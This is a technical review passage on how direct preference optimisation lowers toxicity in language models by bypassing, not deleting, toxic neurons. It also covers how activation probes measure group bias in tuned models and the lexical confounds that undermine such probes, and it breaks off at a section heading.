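Most of this research uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. The training data are prompts with two continuations each, a preferred one $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$. A frozen copy of the original model serves as a reference. For a prompt $w$, let

$$P=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid w)},\qquad N=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid w)},$$

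where $\pi_\theta$ gives probabilities in the model under training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives them in the frozen copy. $P$ and $N$ are the factors by which training has multiplied each probability. DPO minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\log P-\beta\log N)\big],$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ is a constant, often 0.1.

At the start $P=N=1$, so the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred continuation and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626. Leaving the preferred continuation's probability unchanged and cutting the rejected one's to a quarter gives the same loss, because the loss depends only on the ratio $P/N$. Activations don't appear in the formula, so any two internal changes that produce the same probabilities get the same loss, whether they delete an association or bypass it.

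### How a feed-forward layer writes to an activation

Each layer of a transformer, the type of network behind these models, has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes each token's activation separately. Both add their output to the activation instead of replacing it. For an activation $x$, the feed-forward part adds

$$\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=g(k_i\cdot x).$$

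Each $i$ is a neuron. Its key vector $k_i$ determines which activations trigger it, and its value vector $v_i$ is what it adds when triggered. Both are learned weights that stay the same for every text, so only the coefficient $m_i$ depends on the input. In GPT-2 the function $g$ is GeLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative numbers into small negative ones, never below about −0.17.

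Ranking the vocabulary by $u_t\cdot v_i$ gives the words that a value vector $v_i$ promotes, because adding $m_iv_i$ changes the score of token $t$ by $m_i(u_t\cdot v_i)$ if no later layer alters the effect. For example, if $u_t\cdot v_i$ is 0.5 and the coefficient $m_i$ is 2, the token's score rises by 1, which multiplies its probability relative to an unaffected token by about 2.7.

### Toxic vectors that stay in place

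Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used this decomposition to compare GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019 with 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each, before and after DPO. They first trained a linear probe on online comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic, using last-layer activations averaged over each comment. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained the same kind of probe on comments from the same source, and about 90% of theirs were non-toxic. A probe that labelled every comment non-toxic would have scored about 90% on that data, so 94% is less impressive than it sounds.

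The interventions are better evidence that the direction affects what GPT-2 writes. Lee and colleagues selected the 128 value vectors in GPT-2 most similar to the probe's weights. One in layer 19 promotes swear words along with "garbage" and "trash", and another promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". They then had GPT-2 continue 1,199 prompts known to provoke very toxic text, and scored the results with Perspective, an automated toxicity detector. Subtracting the layer-19 vector from the last-layer activations lowered the average score from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245.

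The DPO training used 24,576 pairs built from Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 generated both continuations in each pair, the preferred one normally and the rejected one while being steered toward toxicity with the same probe. DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 and made GPT-2 only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

The weights had barely moved. Every parameter vector kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, including the toxic value vectors and their keys. What fell was the toxic neurons' coefficients. Since the keys were the same, the activations reaching them must have changed. A neuron has a positive coefficient only in the region

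$$\gamma(k)=\{x: g(k\cdot x)>0\},$$

and DPO had shifted the activations in a consistent direction, out of the regions that trigger toxic neurons.

The shift came from many tiny changes to value vectors in earlier layers, but most of these vectors had moved in the opposite direction. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the GeLU activation function, which gives inactive neurons a small negative coefficient. Most neurons are inactive on any given text, so this coefficient reverses what most value vectors add.

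A made-up example shows how little each vector has to move. Suppose a toxic neuron's key $k$ has length 1 and $k\cdot x=0.8$, which gives a coefficient of 0.63. Suppose also that 20,000 inactive neurons in earlier layers have a coefficient of −0.1 each, and that DPO moves each of their value vectors by 0.0005 along $k$. Each neuron adds an extra −0.00005 along $k$, and together they add −1. This lowers $k\cdot x$ to −0.2 and the toxic neuron's coefficient to −0.08, so the neuron has switched off even though its own weights are the same and no other vector has changed noticeably.

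Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the model's ability to produce toxic text but does not remove it, and they supported this by restoring the toxic behaviour in the tuned model. They suspect that the weights moved so little because DPO penalises departures from the reference model. The result may also be unusually clean because of how they made the preference pairs, since the rejected texts were toxic as measured by the same probe they used to find the toxic neurons.

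### How much the toxic neurons explain

Lee and colleagues showed that toxic neurons activate less after DPO, but not that this causes most of the fall in toxicity. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-2 medium and three larger models to test whether it does. Andrew Lee, the lead author of the earlier paper, also co-wrote this one.

They used activation patching on the untuned model, setting the coefficients of chosen neurons to their average values after DPO and leaving everything else alone. If DPO worked mainly by dampening toxic neurons, patching those neurons should reproduce most of its effect. The scores below come from Detoxify, another automated detector.

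| Average toxicity score | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Untuned, 256 most toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Untuned, all four groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

The 256 most toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral and about 3% in Llama and Gemma. The first explanation, which Lee and colleagues developed on GPT-2 medium alone, was therefore least inaccurate for that model.

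To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron adds along the probe's direction $w$, which is proportional to $m_i(v_i\cdot w)$. A neuron can add less toxicity after DPO in four ways. If its value vector $v_i$ points toward toxicity, its coefficient $m_i$ can fall from a positive value, or start negative and fall further. If its value vector points away from toxicity, a positive coefficient can grow, or a negative one can move up toward zero. In the last case, for example, a neuron with $v_i\cdot w=-0.5$ and a coefficient of −0.1 adds 0.05 toward toxicity, and raising the coefficient to −0.06 cuts that to 0.03. Lee and colleagues had considered only the first case. In Llama, each case accounts for about a quarter of the neurons that reduce toxicity.

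Patching all four groups of neurons together lowered toxicity about as much as DPO in Llama and Gemma, and more than DPO in the other two models. Only 52 to 58% of neurons added less toxicity after DPO, and the rest added more. Patching could lower toxicity more than DPO because it left out the neurons that added more. Patching only those neurons raised GPT-2's toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.853.

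These groups are probably better understood as a way to divide up the total reduction in toxicity than as four mechanisms. Yang and colleagues sorted neurons into them after seeing which ones had reduced toxicity. They describe the neurons' shifts as largely random, and across all neurons the correlation between a neuron's shift and its alignment with the probe was at most 0.004. Each group's share of the reduction is also hard to determine. In Mistral, patching the entire first group, about 70,000 neurons, lowered the score only to 0.502, a smaller drop than patching the 256 most toxic neurons produced.

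Another experiment avoids the problem of sorting neurons afterwards. Yang and colleagues changed the coefficients of 55% of neurons by 1% each, choosing the sign from the neuron's alignment with the probe and its original coefficient. They used nothing from the DPO-tuned model. Llama's toxicity fell to 0.241, the same as with DPO, although its continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the originals less well. Tiny changes across much of a network are therefore enough to produce an effect this large.

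Researchers can also reduce toxicity by changing only a few neurons, if the change is large enough. Li and colleagues found 36 active toxic neurons among the 196,608 in mGPT, a multilingual model. Lowering their coefficients by a fixed amount cut average toxicity across 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. This result does not conflict with Yang's finding that DPO itself works mostly through other neurons, because Li and colleagues chose how far to lower the coefficients.

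The main part of the first account is still correct. In all four models, the value vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their versions from before DPO, so the vectors that promote toxic words were still there. But the first account was wrong that DPO worked by turning off a few of them.

### Reading toxicity from tuned models

A toxic value vector can be present in the weights without adding toxicity to the activations. When its neuron's coefficient is zero, the neuron writes nothing, so a probe cannot detect the vector. The vector's presence after tuning therefore doesn't establish whether a probe still works.

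Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, tested whether probes could still detect toxicity in Gemma-3-1B after preference tuning. They generated five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, used a text classifier to pick the least and most toxic reply to each, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 11%. The probes were scored on how well they ranked toxic replies above non-toxic ones, with 0.5 equal to guessing. Probes trained before the tuning scored 0.866, and newly trained ones scored 0.770. Probes could therefore still detect toxicity, but new probes did so less accurately than after ordinary fine-tuning on toxic comments, where they scored 0.958.

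When ten probes, rather than the text classifier, picked the preferred replies, new probes scored 0.992 after DPO, although toxic replies had fallen to 15%. How well probes can detect toxicity after DPO may therefore depend on who or what picked the preferred replies. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition only once and call the results noisy. The new probes' low score when the classifier picked the replies may partly reflect a shortage of toxic replies to train them on.

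If DPO leaves the representation in place because its loss concerns only outputs, a loss that includes activations should remove more of it. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, trained models so that a small classifier could not distinguish the activations of toxic and harmless continuations. In GPT-2 small, DPO made weak changes across many tokens and layers, while their method made strong changes in the later layers, mostly at the toxic words. The methods differed less in their effect on toxicity, which in GPT-2 medium fell from 0.513 to 0.224 with DPO and to 0.206 with erasure. After brief retraining on toxic text, it rose to 0.357 and 0.294 respectively, so either the erasure was incomplete or the model relearned quickly.

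### Larger models and other tuning methods

The word "bypass" may understate what tuning does to modern models. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for weights that harmful answers depend on and ordinary tasks do not. They mainly tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. Setting at most 0.001% of the parameters to zero sharply reduced harmful answers, including hate speech, even when the researchers had disabled the models' refusals. In base models, they couldn't reduce harmful answers this way without also damaging other abilities. They also examined versions of OLMo-3-7B from each stage of training and found that the harmful weights became separable from refusal only from the DPO stage on.

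Preference tuning thus seems both to block harmful text and to reorganise how a model produces it. Orgad and colleagues admit that they can't fully separate the effects of safety training from those of further training in general. Their result is also compatible with tiny changes in the weights. As *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) points out, different internal circuits can compute the same function, so the size of a change is a poor guide to whether the mechanism has changed.

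Orgad and colleagues also found that models without the harmful weights could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. So a representation of harm that survives tuning may help a model recognise harmful content rather than produce it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) gives another reason not to treat a clear representation as a bad sign. Versions of OLMo-1B pretrained on data that included toxic text represented toxicity more distinctly, and the paper argues that this makes toxicity easier to suppress later.

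There is little evidence on other tuning methods. Online reinforcement learning methods, such as PPO and GRPO, train on answers the model produces during training, while DPO usually relies on a fixed set of pairs. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) reports that online methods change internal activity more than DPO does, and suggests that new answers activate parts of the network that were previously little used, though this explanation concerns learning to solve harder problems. In contrast, a survey in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists several studies in which tuning mostly reused or strengthened mechanisms the model already had. None of the studies described here repeats the toxic-vector comparison for online methods.

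### Offensive words and opinions of groups

A toxicity vector promotes offensive words regardless of what they refer to. GPT-2's most likely continuation of "Holy" was a swear word before DPO and "cow" afterwards, and neither is about a group of people. But the sentence "Women are bad at managing people" expresses an attitude without using any offensive words. To represent that attitude, a model has to connect a group with a trait, and it could do so without activating the toxic neurons.

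Toxicity and stereotyping can move in opposite directions. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that storing a model's weights with fewer digits made its output less toxic but more stereotyped. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), models used polite language to express racial stereotypes about speakers of African American English, and a toxicity detector rated this output as fairly harmless.

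Toxicity probes also react to the mere mention of some groups. Among the "toxic" vectors that Li and colleagues found in mGPT, one promotes words for women and girls in many languages, and another promotes "Obama", "politician" and "gender" along with "insult". Making the word "women" more likely is not evidence of a low opinion of women. The training comments are a likely cause. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) explain in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* that words such as "gay" and "black" occur more often in these datasets' abusive texts, so a classifier may flag "She makes me happy to be gay". An early version of Perspective made this error, and *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) found that a later version had reduced but not eliminated it. A model could therefore lower its toxicity score slightly just by mentioning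 such groups less often.

The training pairs limit what we can learn about attitudes from these experiments. Lee and colleagues contrasted plain continuations of Wikipedia sentences with toxic ones, so nothing in their data specifically penalised a politely worded stereotype. If one survived, DPO would therefore not have hidden it. Properly testing whether DPO bypasses a stereotype rather than removing it would require pairs that differ in little besides the stereotype. Yang and colleagues expect to find the same four groups of neurons after DPO on biased and unbiased text, but they did not test this.

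Their own data give some reason for doubt. When they split toxicity in GPT-2 medium into three directions, roughly for curses, milder insults and sexual terms, 74.7% of value vectors pointed toward toxicity on at least one and away from it on another, so the vectors no longer divided cleanly into the four groups. An attitude toward a social group can involve many things, such as competence, warmth and danger, so a single direction may describe it even less well than it describes toxicity. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) similarly found that a method designed to remove factual knowledge worked poorly on toxicity, which suggests that models store different kinds of content differently.

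*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026), a student thesis, is the closest attempt to find a counterpart of toxic neurons for stereotypes. D'Souza trained probes on GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B to tell stereotyped sentences from ones that reverse the stereotype. A small set of attention neurons held much of the information that distinguished the two. Setting these neurons to zero hardly changed how likely the models were to produce stereotyped sentences, whereas subtracting a single toxic vector had cut GPT-2 medium's toxicity by a third. D'Souza chose the neurons because they helped the probe, so the models may not rely on them. D'Souza also did not compare the models before and after tuning.

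## A preference probe for models that decline to answer

D'Souza's probes classified whole sentences, but a probe can also rank the groups themselves. Tuned models often refuse to say whether African Americans or Caucasians are "more positive". To get around this, Tang, Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on harmless word pairs such as "happy" and "sad" (*What Do Llamas Really Think?*, 2023). They then applied it to pairs of countries, ideologies, religions and job titles, and concluded that instruction tuning does not necessarily remove bias from a model's activations.

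### The Bradley–Terry probe

The probe uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that can rank sports teams from their match results. Each team has a score, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that one team beats the other. Here the words play the part of teams. Let $h_a$ and $h_b$ be the activations at the last token of each word. The probe has one list of weights $\theta$, a word's score is $\theta\cdot h$, and the probability that word $a$ ranks above word $b$ is

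$$P(a>b)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot h_a}}{e^{\theta\cdot h_a}+e^{\theta\cdot h_b}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta\cdot(h_a-h_b)}}.$$

If "happy" scores 0.8 and "sad" scores 0.2, the difference is 0.6 and the probability is 1/(1 + e^−0.6), or about 0.65. Training adjusts the weights to give the preferred words in the training pairs the highest probability.

Although the probe takes pairs as input, it scores each word separately and subtracts one score from the other. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) shows how easy this is to overlook. Kirin first concluded that a model stores people's preferences as comparisons between two replies, because a probe trained on differences far outperformed one trained on single replies. After Kirin properly separated the training pairs from the test pairs, the two probes picked the preferred reply 61.5% and 60.8% of the time.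 Kirin withdrew the evidence for the claim and pointed out that linear probes can't settle the question. For the same reason, Tang's probe can't show that a model compares Europe with Africa. Anything that raises the score of a single name, including how common the name is, affects every pair that contains it.

### Training on harmless pairs

Tang and colleagues used the same prompt for every pair: "Do not be prejudiced. Which is more positive: word1 or word2?", followed by a request to reply with one phrase. They had three training sets:

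- 50 moral actions, such as sharing, and 50 immoral ones, such as stealing
- 150 positive and 150 negative emotions
- 500 pairs of whole numbers between −1000 and 1000, with the larger number counting as more positive

The researchers tested thirteen open models with 6 to 70 billion parameters: three sizes each of Llama 2 and Code Llama, Mistral 7B, two sizes of MPT-Instruct, two versions of WizardVicuna and two of GPT-J. All but the GPT-J models were instruction-tuned. The Llama 2, Code Llama and Mistral models gave coherent answers to the harmless questions, so the researchers used those answers as training labels. For the other six models, they supplied the labels themselves, so those probes learned what people consider positive, whether or not the model would have given the same answer.

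Averaged over models, tasks and layers, the probe got 11.7% of the held-out pairs wrong, 27% fewer than the 16.0% for WEAT, the cosine test for word embeddings. Much of the improvement came from number comparisons. WEAT uses fixed positive and negative sets, but whether 6 is the larger number depends on whether it is paired with 1 or 500. On emotions, the probe was only about one percentage point better. The bias test depends on how well a probe trained on one kind of pair works on another. In that setting, the probe was 93% accurate and WEAT was 91% accurate.

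Layers between 30% and 60% of the way through a model averaged 95% accuracy, compared with 84% for the other layers. Tang and colleagues used the middle layer of each model for the bias tests.

### Win rates for countries, ideologies, religions and jobs

For each contested topic, the researchers paired every word in one group with every word in the other and counted how often the probe ranked the first group's word higher. The group's win rate is the share of pairs in which this happened, and 50% means no lean. For example, two European countries might score 0.8 and 0.3 and two African ones 0.5 and 0.2. The European country scores higher in three of the four pairs, so Europe's win rate is 75%. Every win counts equally, regardless of the size of the difference. The pair with scores of 0.8 and 0.2 counts as a full win, although the probe gives that win a probability of only 0.65. The published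 figures are averages over three probes, one for each training set.

In Mistral, European countries had a win rate of 65.6% over African ones, Western countries 59.7% over Eastern ones, and left-wing ideologies 59.6% over right-wing ones. Europe had the higher win rate in ten of the thirteen models, the West in eleven, and left-wing ideologies in twelve. Libertarian ideologies had a higher win rate than authoritarian ones in all thirteen. Win rates departed from 50% most for politics, by an average of 13 points, and least for gender, by an average of 5.6.

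In the text, Tang and colleagues write that every model except one favours African countries over European ones, which contradicts the table and the abstract. They probably swapped the two continents, but even then twelve models would favour Europe in the text, compared with ten in the table. They also write that all thirteen models favour the West. The table is probably more reliable than the text, but it is still a draft. On their code page, Tang and colleagues describe the manuscript as unpublished and expect to replace its datasets. The country lists are also questionable. The 57 "Eastern" and 138 "Western" countries add up to about as many as there are in the world, so the Western list probably includes much of Africa and Latin America.

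In ten models, job titles beginning with "female", such as "female physicist", scored higher than the same titles beginning with "male", contrary to the usual expectation. (The count in the text is eight, perhaps because it includes only statistically significant differences.) Tang and colleagues suggest that Western media link women with positive emotions such as empathy. If so, the high score itself reflects a stereotype. A model could associate "female CEO" with warmth and still associate "male CEO" with competence, and a probe for positivity would miss the second association.

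The results for religion are less clear than the paper's summary, which says that the models favour Christianity and Judaism over Islam. Islam ranked first in no model, but it ranked above Judaism in five, including Mistral. Each religion had only ten branches on the list.

The significance tests treat every pair as a separate observation, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. Fifty countries in each group would make 2,500 pairs from only 100 names.

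Word order adds noise, because the activation of the second word can depend on the first word but not the other way round. The sample output on the code page ranks "democrat" above "libertarian" in one pair and "libertarian" above "democrat" in another. Tang and colleagues put the words in random order, so neither group gains an advantage on average. But if order decides some pairs, the win rates move toward 50%. Scoring each pair in both orders and averaging would have reduced this problem. In Kirin's data, one evaluator with a strong order bias picked the preferred reply 64.7% of the time when scored this way and would have picked it only 57.1% of the time with random order.

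### What a positive score could mean

Tang and colleagues call the result a preference, but they ask the model which word is more positive. A model could give "Somalia" a lower score than "Norway" because English-language news about Somalia is often about war and famine. That score would reflect how people write about Somalia, and the model could give it without having any opinion of the people who live there. Tang and colleagues attribute the results for countries and religions to the English text that the models learned from.

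This measure is also less implicit than it seems, because the prompt explicitly asks the model to compare two groups, even though the probe reads the activations instead of the answer. The instruction "Do not be prejudiced" may also affect the activations. Zhang and colleagues found that a similar request greatly narrowed the differences between groups, so the win rates might be higher without this instruction.

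The direction may represent something broader than liking. For numbers, "more positive" has an arithmetical meaning, yet the probes transferred well between numbers, emotions and actions. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) offers a possible explanation. It reports a direction in Qwen2.5-14B that separated value statements the model supported from ones it opposed. Projections onto this direction correlated at 0.96 with projections onto a direction for pleasant and unpleasant words and, for simple claims about alphabetical order, at 0.995 with projections onto a direction for truth. If Mistral has a similar direction, a high score for a country could reflect pleasantness, approval or a general tendency toward "yes".

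Word frequency is another possible cause, especially for countries. *Richer Countries and Richer Representations* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) found a correlation of 0.82 between how often a country's name appears in BERT's training text and the size of its economy. BERT splits rarer names into more pieces, and its vectors for them are more alike. Haiti's vector was very similar to those of 59 other countries, compared with 21 for France. Tang and colleagues read the activation at the last token, which is only a fragment of the name when the model splits it up.

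Word frequency alone can produce what looks like bias. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini and Fernandez Slezak, 2023) found that standard measures of gender bias in word embeddings tend to classify common words as male, even after the words of the text are shuffled at random, which destroys any real association. Tang's probe could make a similar error if the positive words in its training sets were also the more common ones. Averaging over three quite different training sets gives some protection, since the error would have to point the same way in most of them.

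A different way of measuring preferences can reverse the ranking. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made GPT-4o choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. Its choices implied that it valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. But Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when the model could also answer that it was indifferent. Tang and colleagues did not test GPT-4o, and valuing lives differs from rating words. Still, both are called preferences, and a lean toward Western names in word ratings is poor evidence that a model would favor Western people when choosing whose lives to save.

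### Comparisons before and after tuning

The study tested eleven instruction-tuned models but none of their base versions. The tuned models' win rates differed from 50% by an average of 8.1 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for GPT-J, which had no instruction tuning. But GPT-J also differs from them in age, size and training text, so this gap is very weak evidence about the effect of tuning. The study does include two closely matched pairs. One is WizardVicuna and an "uncensored" version without its safety training. The other is GPT-J before and after further training on posts from 4chan's far-right politics board.

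| Win rate | WizardVicuna | Uncensored version | GPT-J | GPT-J after 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western over Eastern countries | 62.2% | 61.3% | 48.0% | 62.4% |
| European over African countries | 56.1% | 47.6% | 51.6% | 67.3% |
| Left-wing over right-wing ideologies | 61.1% | 65.3% | 71.3% | 44.7% |
| "Female" over "male" job titles | 60.4% | 53.2% | 57.7% | 46.0% |
| Average distance from 50%, all topics | 7.8 points | 8.6 points | 9.2 points | 9.7 points |

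The best evidence that the probe measures something real comes from comparing GPT-J before and after extra training on 4chan. Its lean changed from left to right and from "female" to "male" job titles, as one would expect from that board. But the extra training was ordinary text prediction, not preference tuning, and it changed which words the model saw together. Either a change in word associations or a change in attitude could therefore explain the shift.

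The WizardVicuna pair is closer to a test of safety training. Its two versions hardly differ in their average distance from 50%, but the one with safety training leaned toward Europe and the uncensored one leaned slightly toward Africa. With only one such pair, we can't tell whether safety training caused this difference. The uncensored version also isn't a base model, since both versions learned from answers that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote.

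A tuned model can have a scale from good to bad even if debiasing worked. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) studied vectors for 171 emotions in base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes. The main axis of variation correlated with people's ratings of pleasantness at 0.71 to 0.72 in the base models and 0.76 to 0.78 in the tuned ones. Vectors built from the models' token tables alone, before any layer had run, gave a correlation of about 0.5. Tuning evidently leaves this scale in place, and a model needs one to understand ordinary language. A test for bias therefore needs to measure whether tuning changes where the groups lie on the scale.

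Tang and colleagues did no steering or ablation, so their results also don't show whether the models use the scores. A probe's accuracy can't establish this, as Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) show in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They trained probes to predict which tasks a model would choose to do. Their probe for Qwen-3.5-122B was more accurate than the one for Gemma-3-27B, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.87. In Gemma, steering two tasks in opposite directions changed how often the model chose one of them from about 1% to 99%. The same methods had no comparable effect in Qwen.

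An earlier write-up of that project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, includes the base-model comparison that Tang's study lacks. On topics left out of training, probes predicted the tuned Gemma's choices with a correlation of 0.82 from its own activations and 0.63 from the base model's. A probe on a separate text-embedding model did almost as well as the one on the base model, so much of the base model's signal may just describe the task. The comparison isn't fully matched, because the researchers read the tuned model at a marker that opens its turn and the base model at the last token of the prompt. Tang and colleagues could have run a similar comparison on countries and job titles, since Llama 2 and Mistral have public base versions.

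## Tests of whether a probe reads an attitude or only words

We learn little about attitudes by comparing a base model with its tuned version if the probe only detects words. Sentences that people label as biased tend to contain more slurs, group names and negative adjectives. Activations encode which words a text contains, so a probe can score well by detecting those words, whatever the model's attitude to the group. This problem is called a lexical confound. Likewise, a probe trained on partisan tweets could succeed by detecting slogans, and one trained on pairs such as "happy" and "sad" could succeed by detecting cheerful words.

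Common test material contains telltale words. *A Comprehensive Study of Implicit and Explicit Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) used bag-of-words models, which ignore most word order, to analyse GPT-3.5's answers on StereoSet, a collection of stereotyped and unstereotyped sentences. Words such as "dangerous", "dirty" and "terrorist" strongly predicted that GPT-3.5 would call a sentence a stereotype. "Athletic" and "nurturing" predicted that it would not, although both are common in flattering stereotypes, which a detector of negative words would miss.

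### A word counter that matches the probe

In the invented dataset below, a simple program counts the words "bad" and "slow" and calls a sentence biased if it finds either.

| Sentence | Endorses a stereotype? | Negative words | Word counter's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women are bad managers. | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| Old people are slow learners. | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| Women are good managers. | No | 0 | No |
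| Old people are quick learners. | No | 0 | No |
| It is a myth that women are bad managers. | No | 1 | Yes |
| Nobody here thinks old people are slow learners. | No | 1 | Yes |
| Women should leave management to men. | Yes | 0 | No |
| Old people are lovely, but hire someone young. | Yes | 0 | No |

The counter gets the first four sentences right and the last four wrong. If 95 of 100 test sentences resemble the first four, it scores 95%. A probe that also scores 95% could be detecting attitudes or doing the same as the counter, and we can't tell which from the score. Testing on held-out sentences doesn't help if they come from the same source, because the same words still predict the right answers. Testing on sentences like the last four does help, because a probe that detects attitudes should get them right.

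### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with enough capacity can simply memorise which label goes with each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. No rule of grammar predicts such labels, and a probe has to learn them word by word. They then defined

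$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8% respectively, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network scored slightly higher on the real task, but it could have achieved most of that score by memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 cut the control score to 80.6% and left the real score almost unchanged.

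Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recover which word the model is processing.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task makes "love" either always a noun or always a verb, which is unlike natural language and rewards pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations cannot contain the random labels. An activation that identifies a word does, in a sense, contain the label assigned to that word.

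A more serious problem for attitudes is that a probe can be highly selective without detecting one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the target property. But a probe trained on the invented dataset might detect how unpleasant each adjective is, rather than any attitude to women or old people. Unpleasantness is a real property of words and doesn't help predict random labels, so the probe would still have high selectivity.

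A better control holds the suspected shortcut fixed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether inserting an activation from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer. Activations from earlier in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the true labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A similar control for stereotypes could shuffle the labels among sentences that contain the same adjective.

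### Why a probe uses words even when it doesn't need them

A probe will often use the words even when the activations also contain the attitude itself, as Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They assume that some numbers in the activation depend only on the concept and separate the two classes perfectly, while other numbers merely correlate with the concept. The probe in the proof maximises its margin, the distance between the dividing line and the nearest training example. Logistic regression on perfectly separable data tends toward the same solution if trained long enough.

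The invented activations below show why such a probe uses both kinds of number. Each activation has one number for attitude, which is positive if the sentence is biased, and one for wording, which is positive if the words are harsh.

| Training sentence | Attitude | Wording | Score from attitude alone | Score from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly biased, harsh words | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Mildly unbiased, kind words | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 |
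| Strongly biased, kind words | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Strongly unbiased, harsh words | −3 | 1 | −3 | −1.41 |

A probe along the direction (1, 0) uses only attitude and classifies every sentence correctly, with a margin of 1. A probe along (0.71, 0.71) weighs attitude and wording equally. It also classifies every sentence correctly, but its margin is 1.41, the largest possible here, so training favours it. On a new, mildly biased sentence in very kind words, at (1, −2), the first probe correctly gives 1, but the second gives −0.71 and misclassifies the sentence. If wording correctly separates the sentences nearest the dividing line, using it increases the probe's margin, even though accuracy on the training data cannot rise.

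This also undermines some evidence that a model uses an association. Kumar, Tan and Sharma trained a classifier to predict the sentiment of tweets without relying on the author's race, then applied INLP, which removes one probe direction after another, to erase race. The classifier's accuracy should have stayed the same, but it fell below 60% when race and sentiment were correlated in the data. The probes for race had also picked up sentiment, so INLP removed both. Judging by the drop alone, someone would wrongly conclude that the classifier had been using race.

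They propose a score for how much a classifier depends on a shortcut. It uses only the examples where the usual correlation breaks, such as the last four sentences in the first table. If $\text{Acc}$ is the classifier's accuracy on those examples and $\text{Acc}^*$ is that of a classifier trained on data without the correlation, then

$$\psi=\left|1-\frac{\text{Acc}}{\text{Acc}^*}\right|.$$

An attitude probe that gets 60% of such sentences right would score 0.33 if a clean probe gets 90% right. A score of 0 would mean that the probe doesn't depend on the shortcut.

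### Negated statements

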